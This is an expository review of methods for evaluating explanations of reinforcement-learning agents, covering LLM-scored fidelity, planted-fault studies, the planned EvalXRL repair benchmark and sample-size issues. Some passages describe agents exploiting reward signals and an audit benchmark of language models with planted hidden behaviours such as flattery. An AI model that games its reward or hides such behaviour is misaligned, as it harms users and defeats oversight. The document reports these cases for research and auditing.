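Three DQN agents were trained with different rewards. The Diamond Seeker gets extra reward for achievements related to diamonds, the Item Hoarder gets extra reward for carrying more items, and the Pacifist loses reward for attacking monsters. General knowledge of the game is therefore not enough to explain the agents' behavior. For example, most players would hit a zombie that blocks their way, but the Pacifist may not.

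Each of the 41 scenarios combines an agent, a game state and a question:

| Type of question | Scenarios | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Why | 10 | Why does the agent make a pickaxe and not a sword? |
| What if | 11 | Would it act differently with an empty inventory? |
| Counterfactual | 10 | When will it sleep? |
| Plan | 10 | What does it plan to do next? |

The fidelity score takes four steps:

1. A language model, the evaluator, reads the state, the question and the explanation.
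2. It writes five predictions. Each one names a claim in the explanation, a change to the state that would test the claim, and the action the agent should then take.
3. A program makes each change and runs the agent's policy on the altered state.
4. The score is the share of the five predictions in which the agent takes exactly the predicted action.

One scenario asks why the Diamond Seeker makes a pickaxe and not a sword. Suppose the explanation is that it makes a stone pickaxe because it wants to gather iron, which is a claim that Kim and colleagues use as an example. The predictions and outcomes below are invented:

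| Change to the state | Predicted action | Agent's action | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove all iron from the map | Make a stone sword | Make a stone pickaxe | No |
| Add a stone pickaxe to the inventory | Walk left, towards the iron | Make a stone sword | No |
| Remove all stone from the inventory | Mine the stone in front of it | Mine the stone in front of it | Yes |
| Move the iron one square closer | Make a stone pickaxe | Make a stone pickaxe | Yes |
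| Put a zombie beside the agent | Make a stone pickaxe | Attack the zombie | No |

The explanation scores 2/5, or 0.4, although the first test contradicts its central claim. The third prediction is right because a stone pickaxe requires stone, and anyone who knows the game could have predicted that. The fourth is right because the agent didn't react to the change. An explanation can therefore get a moderate score from knowledge of the game's rules and from changes that don't affect the agent's behavior.

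### Fluent explanations that predict badly

Kim and colleagues also propose an explanation method, Faithful Agentic XAI (FAX), that checks its own claims. A language model first drafts an explanation using four tools: SHAP, HIGHLIGHTS, a search for counterfactuals, and a tool that edits the state and runs the agent. It splits the draft into claims and tests each doubtful one up to three times, using only the last two tools because they show what the agent does. For the claim about iron, it might remove the iron and check whether the agent still makes the pickaxe. Finally, it rewrites the explanation to drop or correct the claims that failed.

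The same language model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the explanations and evaluated them. All scores are on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | Fidelity | Informativeness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw output of the tools | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Language model without tools | 0.14 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Language model with free use of tools | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Fixed sequence of steps, no checking | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
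| Rewriting without checking | 0.18 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| FAX | 0.46 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

The language model without tools had no information about the agent beyond the prompt, and fewer than one in six of the predictions drawn from its explanations were correct. Its explanations were still rated 0.85 for informativeness and 0.99 for fluency. For informativeness, Kim and colleagues told the evaluator to ignore whether the explanation was correct and to judge how confident a user would feel about predicting what the agent would do. A benchmark based only on such ratings would have placed this method close to FAX.

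Access to the tools made little difference by itself. The language models that used them without checking their claims scored 0.17 and 0.18, which is not a clear improvement on 0.14 given the variation between runs. They could also edit the state and run the agent, but they lacked a step that made them test what they had written.

The comparison with rewriting supports this. Kim and colleagues had the language model reflect on the same drafts and rewrite them without running any tests. The rewrites scored 0.18 in a separate evaluation where FAX scored 0.40, so the fair difference is 0.22 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.28). FAX did better than rewriting in 34 of the 41 scenarios, and rewriting alone did no better than the original draft.

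FAX also used 2.6 times as much text processing as the version without checking. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare FAX with a method that made as many extra queries to the agent without tying them to specific claims. Some of the gain may therefore come from seeing more of the agent's behaviour.

### An explanation that sets its own test

The evaluator derives its predictions from the explanation, so different explanations get different tests. An explanation that makes a few simple claims may get easier tests than one that describes a whole strategy. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend reading fidelity alongside informativeness, but informativeness is only a rating and doesn't measure how hard the tests were. They suggest adding a fixed set of test states. This would also let researchers measure how well the evaluator predicts the agent without an explanation, a baseline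 the benchmark lacks.

FAX also has an advantage because its checks closely resemble the scoring, since both change the state and run the agent. If FAX finds that the agent makes the pickaxe even without iron, it can include this in the explanation, and the evaluator can repeat it as a prediction that is certain to come true. In their tests on tabular data, Kim and colleagues reduced the credit to 0.3 for predictions that copied a change from the explanation, because these don't test how well the evaluator understood it. They describe no such reduction for Crafter. Reporting a real test result is a legitimate way to explain an agent, but repeating that result doesn't show that the evaluator can predict anything else. Saliency methods had a similar advantage when they altered pixels in the same way as the test.

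The evaluator's ability also affects the score. With the smaller Qwen3-8B as the evaluator, FAX's score fell from 0.46 to 0.28, and its lead over the raw tool output shrank from 0.26 to 0.11. The ranking of the five methods tested hardly changed (Spearman correlation 0.9). This suggests that the ranking doesn't depend heavily on the evaluator, but both evaluators belong to the same family as the model that wrote the explanations.

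No people took part. Kim and colleagues say that a study with human participants is needed to confirm that the higher scores mean that people understand better.

### Prior knowledge that passes for fidelity

A language model may predict well because of its prior knowledge of the task. Kim and colleagues show this with three well-known datasets, on diabetes, reoffending (COMPAS) and German credit. For each, they explained a classifier and tested whether changing a person's data moved the predicted probability in the direction the explanation implied. Guessing would score about 0.5.

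The language model without tools had the highest average of all the methods, 0.74, compared with 0.70 for FAX. It hadn't examined the classifiers, and its prompt lacked the dataset description that FAX received. But its training data presumably linked high blood glucose to diabetes and earlier crimes to reoffending, and the classifiers had learned the same patterns.

Kim and colleagues then removed the most important feature from each dataset (glucose, the number of earlier crimes and the loan amount) and retrained the classifiers. The language model would still treat the missing feature as important, but the new classifiers couldn't use it.

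| Dataset | No tools, original | No tools, retrained | FAX, original | FAX, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| COMPAS | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| German credit | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Published average | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

The size of the drop without tools is uncertain because Kim and colleagues report inconsistent figures. They give the retrained average as 0.60 in their tables but 0.68 in their text, where the COMPAS score is 0.54 instead of 0.44. The three scores in the appendix average 0.63, or 0.66 with the higher COMPAS score, and neither matches a published average. All four averages are below 0.74, but most of the drop comes from COMPAS, and the diabetes score rose. They present the result as a diagnostic because retraining also changes a classifier in other ways. The high score on the original classifiers is the stronger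 evidence, because it shows that a method can do well on this test without looking at the model it explains.

Prior knowledge can also mislead a predictor about agents. In *Mental Modelling of Reinforcement Learning Agents by Language Models*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) gave language models a record of an agent's recent states, actions and rewards, with no explanation, and asked what it would do next. In Mountain Car, where a car must rock back and forth to get up a hill, accuracy was above 75%, compared with 33% for guessing. In this game, accuracy with an explanation would have to be well above 75% to show that the explanation was useful.

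The language models made a consistent error near the end of an episode. They expected the agent to ease off to avoid overshooting, but it kept accelerating to the right. They made this error however much of the agent's history they had seen. Lu and colleagues suspect that the models assume the agent acts optimally. If so, a language model is least reliable as a predictor when the agent is faulty. The researchers also asked the models whether a proposed next action was right. GPT-4o's answers were correct 85% of the time when marked by a human reviewer, and 81% when marked against what the agent did. The difference between the two ways of marking was not statistically significant across the four models tested, all of which are now old.

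### Hiding the name of the game

*Do LLMs Explain or Remember?*, an August 2026 workshop paper by Suntharamoorthy, Betten and colleagues, tested whether language models recognise a familiar game instead of reading the data. The researchers collected 44 failed landings in Lunar Lander and asked GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.2 to explain each one. They asked again after removing the game's name and reversing the order of the numbers that describe the state. GPT-5 rated all the explanations on six qualities, judging correctness against a human-written explanation.

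GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 gave less correct explanations of the disguised game, but their scores for the other five qualities, such as helpfulness and coherence, stayed about the same or rose. Averaging the six scores would have hidden the drop in correctness. DeepSeek-R1 improved on all six.

Suntharamoorthy and colleagues take the drop in correctness as a sign that GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 draw on what they remember about Lunar Lander. This is plausible, but the name is also useful information. A person who didn't know that the numbers described a spacecraft would probably explain the crash less well too. A better test would change the game so that memory gives the wrong answer. For example, it could swap the effects of the left and right engines and describe the new controls in the prompt.

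The ratings are also weak evidence for comparing the three models, because GPT-5 rated its own explanations along with the others. One of the researchers read all the rated explanations and found the ratings mostly reliable, but the paper gives no figure for the researcher's agreement with GPT-5.

### Running the explanation as a program

Some text explanations can be tested without a reader. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (Terra, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) groups the states in which an agent took a certain action and describes what each group has in common. For instance, an antenna agent tilts upwards when interference is below medium and signal quality is low. A language model only translates the user's question into a database query, and a template produces the text. When three language models wrote the text instead, they left out some of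 the information.

They then turn the sentences into rules, count how often the rules give the same action as the agent, and use the rules to control the environment. The Cart Pole figures below are averages over several settings, and reward is given as a share of the highest value in that game.

| Task and version of the rules | Agreement with the agent | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole, thresholds chosen by a decision tree | 74.0% | 14.7% |
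| Cart Pole, thresholds at the median | 72.4% | 20.1% |
| Antenna, six levels per feature | 80.2% | 10.10 |
| Antenna, two levels per feature | 70.4% | 10.88 |

The original antenna agent earned 11.08. In both tasks, the rules that matched the agent's actions more often earned less reward, as also happens with surrogate trees. The Cart Pole explanations describe about three-quarters of the agent's actions correctly, but following them would soon let the pole fall.

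This test avoids the bias of a language model, and the rules add no prior knowledge to the explanation. But it works only for explanations that consist of conditions and actions. To turn "it wants to gather iron" into a rule, someone must first decide what it implies, a step that Kim and colleagues leave to their evaluator. Terra and colleagues also didn't compare their scores with human judgements.

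### Do language models rank explanations as people do?

A language model could be much better or worse than people at using explanations and still be a good stand-in, as long as it put the explanations in the same order. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, state when this is guaranteed. If people score μ₁ with one explanation and μ₂ with another, and the language model's scores differ from theirs by ε₁ and ε₂, the order is the same whenever

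|ε₁ − ε₂| < |μ₁ − μ₂|

One example is a study that taught people to estimate blood alcohol. People who saw counterfactual explanations got 63.6% of the test questions right, and those who saw causal explanations got 61.4%. If a language model scored 15 percentage points higher than people with both types, the order would stay the same. If it scored 12 points higher with counterfactual explanations and 15 points higher with causal ones, the order would reverse, at 75.6% and 76.4%. Small differences between explanations are therefore the hardest for a language model to reproduce.

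Kenny and colleagues tested 14 language models on adapted versions of five human studies, none of them about reinforcement learning. The models' rankings generally leaned in the same direction as people's, and OpenAI and Qwen models agreed with people most closely. In a study where healthcare professionals used three kinds of explanation to improve a classifier, 12 of the 14 models had a positive correlation with the human ranking, but only five correlations were clearly above zero after accounting for sampling error. With three explanations, two unrelated rankings correlate positively half the time, so a positive correlation from a single model is weak evidence that it agrees with people.

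The formula for blood alcohol is probably in the models' training data, so the researchers instead gave the models invented relationships between features called x1, x2 and so on. This prevented the models from reproducing a memorized answer, but it also meant that the models and the people did different tasks.

Kenny and colleagues don't expect language models to replace user testing. *ConSim* (2025) has language models predict another model's output from explanations. It likewise treats the results as an approximation that can justify a later study with people.

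The Ms. Pac-Man study shows how a capable language model could rank explanations differently from people. People did far better with the video than with the reward forecast, partly because they made poor use of the minus sign that identified one agent. A language model that noticed the sign might do better with the forecast than with the video. Its answers would be better than people's, but a developer who relied on its ranking might choose an explanation that most people can't use.

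## Do explanations help find and repair a faulty agent?

Developers often want an explanation because an agent is misbehaving. *BXRL* (Rachum et al.) mentions robotaxis that learned to brake unnecessarily hard near cyclists, which makes the taxis more likely to be hit from behind. A developer who can predict every hard stop may still not know what to change to prevent them.

To test whether explanations help people find and repair a faulty agent, researchers can plant a fault themselves. For example, they could train one cart agent with all four readings and another without the reading for the pole's angle. They would then show people explanations of both agents and ask which one has a fault and what it is. Planting the fault gives researchers a ground truth that they lack for ordinary agents, but only about the fault itself. The fault has to be hard to notice by watching the agent, because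 otherwise people could find it without an explanation.

### A frog that avoids the river

Sequeira and Gervasio (2019), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, trained three agents to play Frogger, in which a frog crosses a road and then jumps across a river on floating logs. Two of the agents had a built-in weakness. The study's numbers come from 2,000 test games per agent.

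| Agent | Design | Average level reached | Lives lost in the river | Lives lost to cars | Lives lost to the move limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised | Sees cars at a moderate distance | 4.6 | 2,395 | 1,051 | 14 |
| High-vision | Sees cars from far away | 2.0 | 411 | 888 | 3,027 |
| Fear-water | Loses 10,000 points for dying in the river, not 200 | 1.0 | 0 | 3,604 | 2,396 |

The high-vision agent is so cautious on the road that it usually runs out of moves. The fear-water agent crosses the road but never jumps onto a log.

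Sequeira and Gervasio made 11 kinds of video summary, most of them with four clips of about five seconds. Some showed only common situations, some only rare ones, and others showed moments when the agent's predicted reward was high or its choice of action was uncertain. They recruited 82 people online and analysed the answers of 77. Each person saw six kinds of summary, with the three agents side by side, and believed the agents were human players. They judged where each player needed practice, whether it could reach advanced levels and whether it needed help.

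The table compares how people judged the three agents relative to one another with how the agents actually performed. It gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two, which ranges from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for the greatest possible difference.

| Clips shown | Who can reach advanced levels | Who needs help |
|---|---|---|
| Common situations | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Rare situations | 0.92 | 0.03 |
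| Half common, half rare | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| One clip of each kind | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| One long sequence from a bad situation to a good one | 0.12 | 0.02 |

The summary showing common situations gave the best result of all 11 on one question and the worst on the other. Mixing common and rare situations worked well for both questions, but adding more variety did not. People who saw one clip of each kind did poorly at judging the agents and were the least confident in their answers.

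No summary showed people where the fear-water agent needed practice, and divergence on that question ranged from 0.44 to 0.80. Sequeira and Gervasio report that viewers thought the agent needed practice everywhere, when its real difficulty was jumping onto the logs. However, their answer key was the number of deaths in each part of the screen, and this agent never died in the river because it never went in. A viewer who correctly answered "the river" would have scored badly. The key also left out lives lost to the move limit, which made up 70% of the high-vision agent's losses. The scores therefore reflected whether people could tell where an agent died, not whether they could find its fault.

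The study also had no group that saw randomly chosen clips or ordinary footage, so it can compare the summaries with each other but can't show that any of them helped.

### An agent that can't see its own ship

In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, Olson and colleagues (2021) planted a fault that was harder to notice. They trained one Space Invaders agent on the full screen and another on a screen that hid its own ship. After 160 million training steps, the second agent scored about as well as the first. Other faults had been too obvious or had made no difference. An agent that saw half the screen stayed in that half, and one that couldn't see bullets spent most of its time hiding. An agent that couldn't see the barriers learned where they were.

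Sixty people without expertise in machine learning played the game for five minutes and watched a video of each agent. They said which agent they thought had a malfunction and whether it was blind to the aliens, the bullets, the ship or the barriers. They then studied 20 explanations, ten for each agent, and noted what the agent seemed to pay attention to. After seeing a chart of their notes, they answered the same questions again.

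Each explanation was a counterfactual that showed the original screen, a changed screen and the differences between them side by side. For half the participants, an image generator produced the changed screen. For the other half, it was a real screen from a recording of 25 million steps, the one that the agent's network represented most similarly to the original.

| | Drawn screens, before | Drawn screens, after | Real screens, before | Real screens, after |
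|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the faulty agent | 17 of 30 | 27 of 30 | 19 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Named the fault | 0 of 30 | 18 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 5 of 30 |

With drawn screens, the share of participants who picked the faulty agent rose from 57% to 90%, and 60% could also name the fault. Someone guessing at random would get both right 12.5% of the time (½ × ¼), which is seven or eight of the 60 participants, but none did before the explanations. The videos probably misled people, because an agent that moves and aims its ship well looks as if it can see the ship.

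There was no group that answered twice without explanations, but the group with real screens is a reasonable substitute. It went through the same procedure and didn't improve at picking the faulty agent, so a second attempt alone doesn't explain the gain from drawn screens. The fall from 19 to 14 was not statistically significant. (Olson and colleagues also state that both kinds of explanation helped significantly, which contradicts their own table.)

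The drawn screens worked because they never moved the faulty agent's ship. The real screens sometimes did, and they often differed from the original in many ways at once, such as by adding aliens or restarting the game. For this task, being close to the original mattered more than being realistic. In *GANterfactual-RL*, Huber and colleagues studied a Space Invaders agent with the same flaw. In their examples, both their own pictures and those of Olson and colleagues sometimes moved the ship for a normal agent, but never moved the hidden ship for the faulty one. The pattern therefore doesn't depend on one image generator.

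The fault suited the explanation unusually well, though, because counterfactual pictures show which objects change and the faulty agent could not detect one of the objects. An agent trained with the wrong reward might detect everything on the screen, so the pictures might not reveal its fault in the same way. People also chose from a list of four possible faults, and some said that the chart of their own notes had influenced them most.

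### Scoring the repair

Neither study asked anyone to fix the agent. EvalXRL, which Rachum and colleagues proposed in August 2026, is designed to test repair, based on the idea that understanding a mechanism means being able to fix it. A language model that writes code, called the coder, receives a broken agent and one explanation method. It tries to repair the agent and is scored on how much of the lost performance it recovers.

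The coder works without internet access. It can read the code, run experiments, change settings and retrain the agent. Each explanation method comes as a dossier of papers, code, documentation and analysis tools, and the coder can use it repeatedly. It might suspect from one explanation that the agent undervalues distant rewards, for instance, and then request another to check. When the coder submits its repair, a separate system that it can't alter runs the agent and calculates

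score = (P_repaired − P_broken) / (P_clean − P_broken)

P is the agent's performance on the task, and "clean" means the agent without the fault. Scores below 0 count as 0, and scores above 1 count as 1.

Suppose the broken agent earns 20 points, the clean agent earns 100, and a coder using the explanation method repairs the broken agent to 60. The score is (60 − 20) / (100 − 20) = 0.5. If a coder without any explanation method repairs the same agent to 52 points, that score is 0.4, so the method's lift, or the amount it adds, is 0.1. Without this no-method control, the method would get credit for the coder's own skill. In RICE's retraining tests, randomly chosen states served as the same kind of control. Rachum and colleagues cite ALMANACS, a 2023 benchmark with a language model as predictor, in which no explanation method beat the no-explanation baseline.

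In a second control, the coder gets a plain-language description of the fault. If this coder reached 84 points in the same example, its score would be 0.8. Knowing the fault would add 0.4 to the score, and the explanation method would have provided a quarter of that gain. The remaining gap of 0.2 to a perfect score would reflect the difficulty of carrying out the repair.

Counting negative scores as 0 can hide the harm a method does. If a method led the coder to a repair that earned only 12 points, its uncapped score would be −0.1. Rachum and colleagues therefore plan to report the uncapped score as well.

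### The planned faults

The current plan has nine faults in three simulated environments:

| Environment | Fault | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Treasure grid | Training caps large rewards | Large and small treasures seem equally good |
| Treasure grid | The agent loses points for every step | It hovers near small treasures |
| Treasure grid | The discount factor is 0.3, not 0.99 | It settles for small treasures nearby |
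| Treasure grid | A large treasure is worth 1.5 points, not 10 | It stays near small treasures |
| Data centre cooling | The agent trained in summer and works in winter | It meets unfamiliar weather |
| Data centre cooling | A sensor reads 5°C too high | It reacts to heat that isn't there |
| Data centre cooling | The agent can exploit the reward for saving energy | It keeps changing its settings and breaks temperature limits |
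| Traffic lights | The agent trained on quiet roads and works at rush hour | It meets unfamiliar traffic |
| Traffic lights | The agent can exploit the reward for throughput | It keeps switching the lights, and queues grow |

Changing the discount factor can change an agent's behaviour. With a factor of 0.99, a 10-point treasure four steps away is worth 10 × 0.99⁴ = 9.6 points now, and a 1-point treasure one step away is worth 0.99, so the agent goes for the larger one. With a factor of 0.3, the larger treasure is worth 0.08 and the smaller one 0.3, so the agent takes the smaller one.

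Several faults on the treasure grid lead to similar behaviour, which makes them a good test of explanations. An explanation that only shows that the agent prefers small treasures doesn't help the coder tell them apart. But the coder can also read the code, where a discount factor of 0.3 is easy to see. If it finds most faults this way and scores 0.95 without an explanation, no explanation method can add more than 0.05. Rachum and colleagues argue that finding these faults requires reasoning about behaviour as well as inspecting code. Their argument is more convincing for the changes in weather and traffic, where no line of code is wrong.

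EvalXRL has been designed but has no results yet. Rachum and colleagues leave the pilot to a later paper, and no pilot or public release seems to have appeared by early December 2026. They plan to start with three or four methods, including reward decomposition, counterfactuals and text explanations, and to run each combination of method and fault at least six times.

### Three predictions

Rachum and colleagues predict that the best method will depend on the fault, so no single ranking will hold for all faults. To test this, they plan to shuffle the method labels within each fault and check whether the differences between methods' scores vary more from fault to fault in the real data than in the shuffled data.

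This test works if it shuffles individual runs, but not if it shuffles each method's average, and the paper doesn't make clear which is intended. Suppose method A averages 0.6 on one fault and 0.2 on another, while method B does the reverse. The better method then depends on the fault, which is a strong interaction. But shuffling these averages within each fault produces an equally strong interaction half the time, so the test would find nothing unusual. Shuffling individual runs would mix good and bad repairs across the methods and bring their averages closer together, so the real interaction would stand out.

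Second, they predict that a coder who knows the fault will do well but not always perfectly, because repairing a fault can be harder than diagnosing it.

The third prediction is that, for at least one fault, some methods will leave the coder worse off than having no explanation. The expected reason is that an explanation can describe a real symptom that isn't the cause. For example, a saliency map might correctly show that the treasure agent focuses on small treasures nearby. The coder might then lower the reward for small treasures and never check the discount factor.

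Audits of language models give some support for this prediction. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) planted 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, in 56 language models and had another language model investigate them. The investigator found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs by chatting alone, but in only 22.3% when it could also steer the model's internal activity towards honesty, partly because steered models reported faults they didn't have. Some tools that produced good evidence in separate tests didn't help the investigator, which often didn't use them or failed to interpret the evidence. Other tools helped, and the best, which had a second model write many varied prompts, raised success to 58.0%. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) trained 720 small language models to follow known decision rules and had another model predict their decisions from ten examples.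 When the trained models gave no explanations, accuracy was 75.0% without any tool and 79.7% with the best gradient method, but most tools that read a model's internals made little difference. The models' own explanations raised accuracy from 73.0% to 81.8% when true, and seemed to lower it slightly, from 75.0% to 73.1%, when false.

### What a repair score leaves open

EvalXRL would score each method together with its dossier, so better examples or clearer documentation could raise the score without any change to the explanations. Rachum and colleagues intend to publish the dossiers and suggest comparing a detailed and a minimal one for each method. One of the planned methods also uses its own language model to query a simulator and write explanations. Any improvement in the score could come partly from this extra reasoning, so a fair control would give a second language model to the coder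 working without an explanation method.

The coder may also recognise common bugs from its training data. Subtracting the no-method score removes much of this advantage, but an explanation can add little when the coder already recognises the fault. Rachum and colleagues suggest using new combinations of faults and asking the coder to identify each bug from a description before it sees the agent.

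The faults are artificial. Real systems also fail because of corrupted data or differences between the software used in training and in operation. Success on the artificial faults would be weak evidence that explanations help with these failures. Bugs from real projects would be more realistic, but they are often hard to isolate from the rest of the project.

It is also unclear how well the results would apply to people. Rachum and colleagues argue that a method that fails to help a language model is unlikely to help a human, and they want to use EvalXRL to filter out such methods until they have compared language models with people. This filter could wrongly reject visual explanations, such as the videos in the Ms. Pac-Man study, because a coder that works mainly with text might get little from them. The suggested comparison with about 12 human readers could reveal such errors, but it should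 include methods that did not help the coder.

Using a method repeatedly may also help people less than EvalXRL assumes. Rachum and colleagues cite a study of ASQ-IT, a tool for searching recordings of an agent for chosen situations. People who watched a fixed HIGHLIGHTS summary made more correct first guesses than people who used ASQ-IT. ASQ-IT users did better than the HIGHLIGHTS group only after checking their guesses.

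### When the policy isn't at fault

An agent can also fail when its policy is sound. For example, a cart's policy might choose to push right while a broken motor pushes left. *Diagnosing Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning based Systems* (Natan, Stern and Kalech, 2026) provides a benchmark for this problem, with 63,000 recordings from seven environments, including Cart Pole, Breakout and Pong. In each recording, a fault replaces some of the policy's actions with others, either at every step or with a set probability.

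The task is to work out from the recorded states which actions failed and how. With two actions, as in Cart Pole, there are three possible faults: the motor always pushes left, always pushes right, or swaps the two. A diagnosis program can look up what the policy chose in a recorded state, simulate the result and compare it with the next recorded state. If the policy chose right but the cart moved as if pushed left, the motor either always pushes left or swaps the directions. Checking a state in which the policy chose left would distinguish the two. If the fault is intermittent, a single normal push no longer rules out any of these faults.

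Faults are harder to diagnose when the environment is random. In Frozen Lake, another of the seven environments, an agent can slip on the ice, so an unexpected move doesn't prove that anything is broken. Diagnosis is also harder when states are missing from the recording, because several faults may fit what remains.

Explaining why a policy chose an action is different from diagnosing a fault in how the agent carries it out. A correct explanation of why the policy chose to push right could reveal nothing about the motor. A diagnosis program of this kind would find no fault in the fear-water frog, which carries out every action as its policy chooses. The wrong temperature reading in EvalXRL and the wrong availability flag in *Naraka: Bladepoint* fall between these two cases.

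Diagnosis is easier to score than explanation because the researchers know which action each fault replaced. But Natan and colleagues haven't yet tested any diagnosis program on their recordings, so the benchmark's difficulty is unknown.

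## How much data does a trustworthy ranking need?

EvalXRL will run each combination of explanation method and fault at least six times, because a single good repair could be luck. Chance affects every other comparison of explanation methods too, and it has several sources:

| What varies | Example | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| The training run | Two cart agents learn to balance the pole using different inputs | Train several agents |
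| The states | Neighbouring frames of Pac-Man look almost the same | Draw states from separate episodes |
| The explanation method | RISE covers the screen with random masks | Explain the same state several times |
| The participants | Some people are better at the quiz than others | Recruit more people |
| The evaluator | Kim and colleagues got lower scores from a smaller language model | Use several evaluators |

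Collecting more of one kind of data doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from having too little of another. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) compares an agent to a single laboratory rat and the learning algorithm to the rat's subspecies. Timing one rat in a maze a thousand times gives a precise result for that rat but reveals little about other rats. *Interpretability in Action* (2024), which studied one trained Minecraft agent, describes its research team as "a behavioral biology lab with a single rat".

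### A thousand states from one agent

In the Atari comparison by Huber and colleagues, SARFA averaged 1.70 in Pac-Man on the advantage with black fill, and Occlusion Sensitivity averaged 1.23. The standard deviations, which measure how much the scores vary between states, were 0.8 and 1.6. The standard error measures how far an average is likely to be from its true value. If the 1,000 states were independent, the standard error of the gap would be

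√(0.8² / 1000 + 1.6² / 1000) = 0.057

The gap of 0.47 is therefore about 8 standard errors wide, and researchers usually regard anything above 2 as unlikely to be luck.

But the states come from one agent's play, so they aren't independent. If neighbouring states have a correlation of ρ that decays geometrically with distance, n states carry about as much information as n × (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.9, the 1,000 states would be worth only 53, and the gap would shrink to 1.9 standard errors. The real correlation is unknown. The calculation also ignores that both methods explained the same states, and accounting for this could make the gap more or less certain.

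The larger problem is that Huber and colleagues trained only one agent per game. Suppose SARFA's lead varies between Pac-Man agents with a standard deviation of 0.5 (an invented figure). With k agents and 1,000 independent states in total, the standard error is

√(0.5² / k + 3.2 / 1000)

where 3.2 is 0.8² + 1.6². For one agent this gives 0.50, so the gap is less than one standard error. A million states from the same agent would hardly change that. Ten agents with 100 states each would bring the standard error down to 0.17 and the gap up to 2.8 standard errors, without requiring any more saliency maps.

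SARFA beat Occlusion Sensitivity on this score in all four games, each with its own agent. If the two methods were equally good, one of them would still win all four games one time in eight. These four wins are a better guide to how the methods would compare on a new agent than the 8 standard errors, but they are much weaker evidence.

### Four hundred answers about four agents

In the Ms. Pac-Man study, Towers and colleagues collected 400 answers per method to questions with four options. Guessing would get 25% right on average, with a standard error of √(0.25 × 0.75 / 400), or about 2.2 percentage points. The next-action sentence scored 28.7%, which is 1.7 standard errors above guessing, so its lead could easily be luck. The reward forecast scored 34.9%, which is 4.6 standard errors above guessing, and the video scored 53.0%, which is about 13 above.

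These figures also assume independent answers, although each person answered four questions per method, but the effect is small. The published counts imply that 9 people got no answers right with the video, 24 got one, 23 got two, 33 got three and 11 got all four. These scores vary slightly more than they would if the answers were independent, and correcting for this raises the video's standard error from 2.5 to 2.9 points. The correction for the other methods is similar or smaller.

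Several people also answered the same question. Pairing the 20 game situations (five for each goal) with the four agents gave 80 different questions, and five people per method answered each one. If answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.2, the standard error at chance rises from 2.2 to 2.9 percentage points. The forecast would still be 3.4 standard errors above chance.

The forecast's lead over guessing is much less certain to hold for other agents. There was one agent per goal, so there are only four independent results. With the forecast, people recognised the agent whose goal was to die 50.5% of the time, and the other three about 30% of the time on average. The standard error across the four results is at least 5.2 points, so the forecast is at most 1.9 standard errors above guessing. With only four results, a lead must be about 3.2 standard errors to meet the usual 5%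 significance threshold. The video's accuracy for the four agents was about 69%, 57%, 45% and 41%. That gives a standard error of 6.5 points and a lead of 4.3 standard errors, which meets the threshold.

This calculation treats the four agents as a random sample, but Towers and colleagues deliberately gave them different goals. Some of the variation therefore comes from the goals and some from the training runs. Training several agents per goal would separate the two.

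### What happens when researchers retrain the agent

Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, tested how much an explanation changes from one training run to the next. They trained 100 neural networks to copy the same optimal policy for a taxi that has to complete five jobs without running out of fuel. The networks differed only in the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices, including the network's starting weights. Using a model checker, a program that checks every situation a policy can reach, they found that 82 of the networks behaved identically and always finished the five jobs.

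Gross and colleagues then used a gradient method to rank the taxi's ten inputs by importance for each network. They print only the nine rankings that at least two networks shared, which cover 21 of the 82 networks. Each of the other 61 therefore seems to have had a ranking of its own, which would make 70 different rankings among 82 agents that behaved identically.

The printed rankings are similar, though. All nine put the same input first, and the lowest Spearman correlation between any two of them is 0.85. Some of the differences may come from inputs with nearly equal scores swapping places. The unprinted rankings could vary more.

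When Gross and colleagues extended the task to seven jobs, five of the networks had success rates of 0%, 0%, 18%, 94% and 100%. Because the networks differed this much, their different explanations could all be correct, each for its own network. The study didn't check whether one could predict from the rankings which networks would fail.

These networks all learned from the same recorded decisions. Agents that learn by trial and error also collect different experience, so their explanations would probably vary more. *Why2Speak* (2026) measures how much a reinforcement-learning policy's behaviour depends on its reasoning. Three training runs that rewarded accuracy scored +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, and three that rewarded faithfulness scored +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063. Each result was statistically significant against that run's own controls, yet one has the opposite sign from the rest. The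 two groups' averages differ by 0.056, with a standard error of 0.054, so the six runs don't show that the choice of reward made a difference.

Neither study ranked several explanation methods, and no published work seems to have tested whether such a ranking holds when a set of agents is retrained. Beylier and colleagues examined 50 agents for each set of rules in their version of Pong, but they compared the agents, not the fidelity of the explanation methods.

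### How many agents are enough?

Researchers who compare learning algorithms have studied this problem for longer. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained the same algorithm ten times on a simulated running robot, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five, and the difference between the groups was significant on a standard test (p = 0.0016), although both groups used the same algorithm. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a result from one seed "an anecdote".

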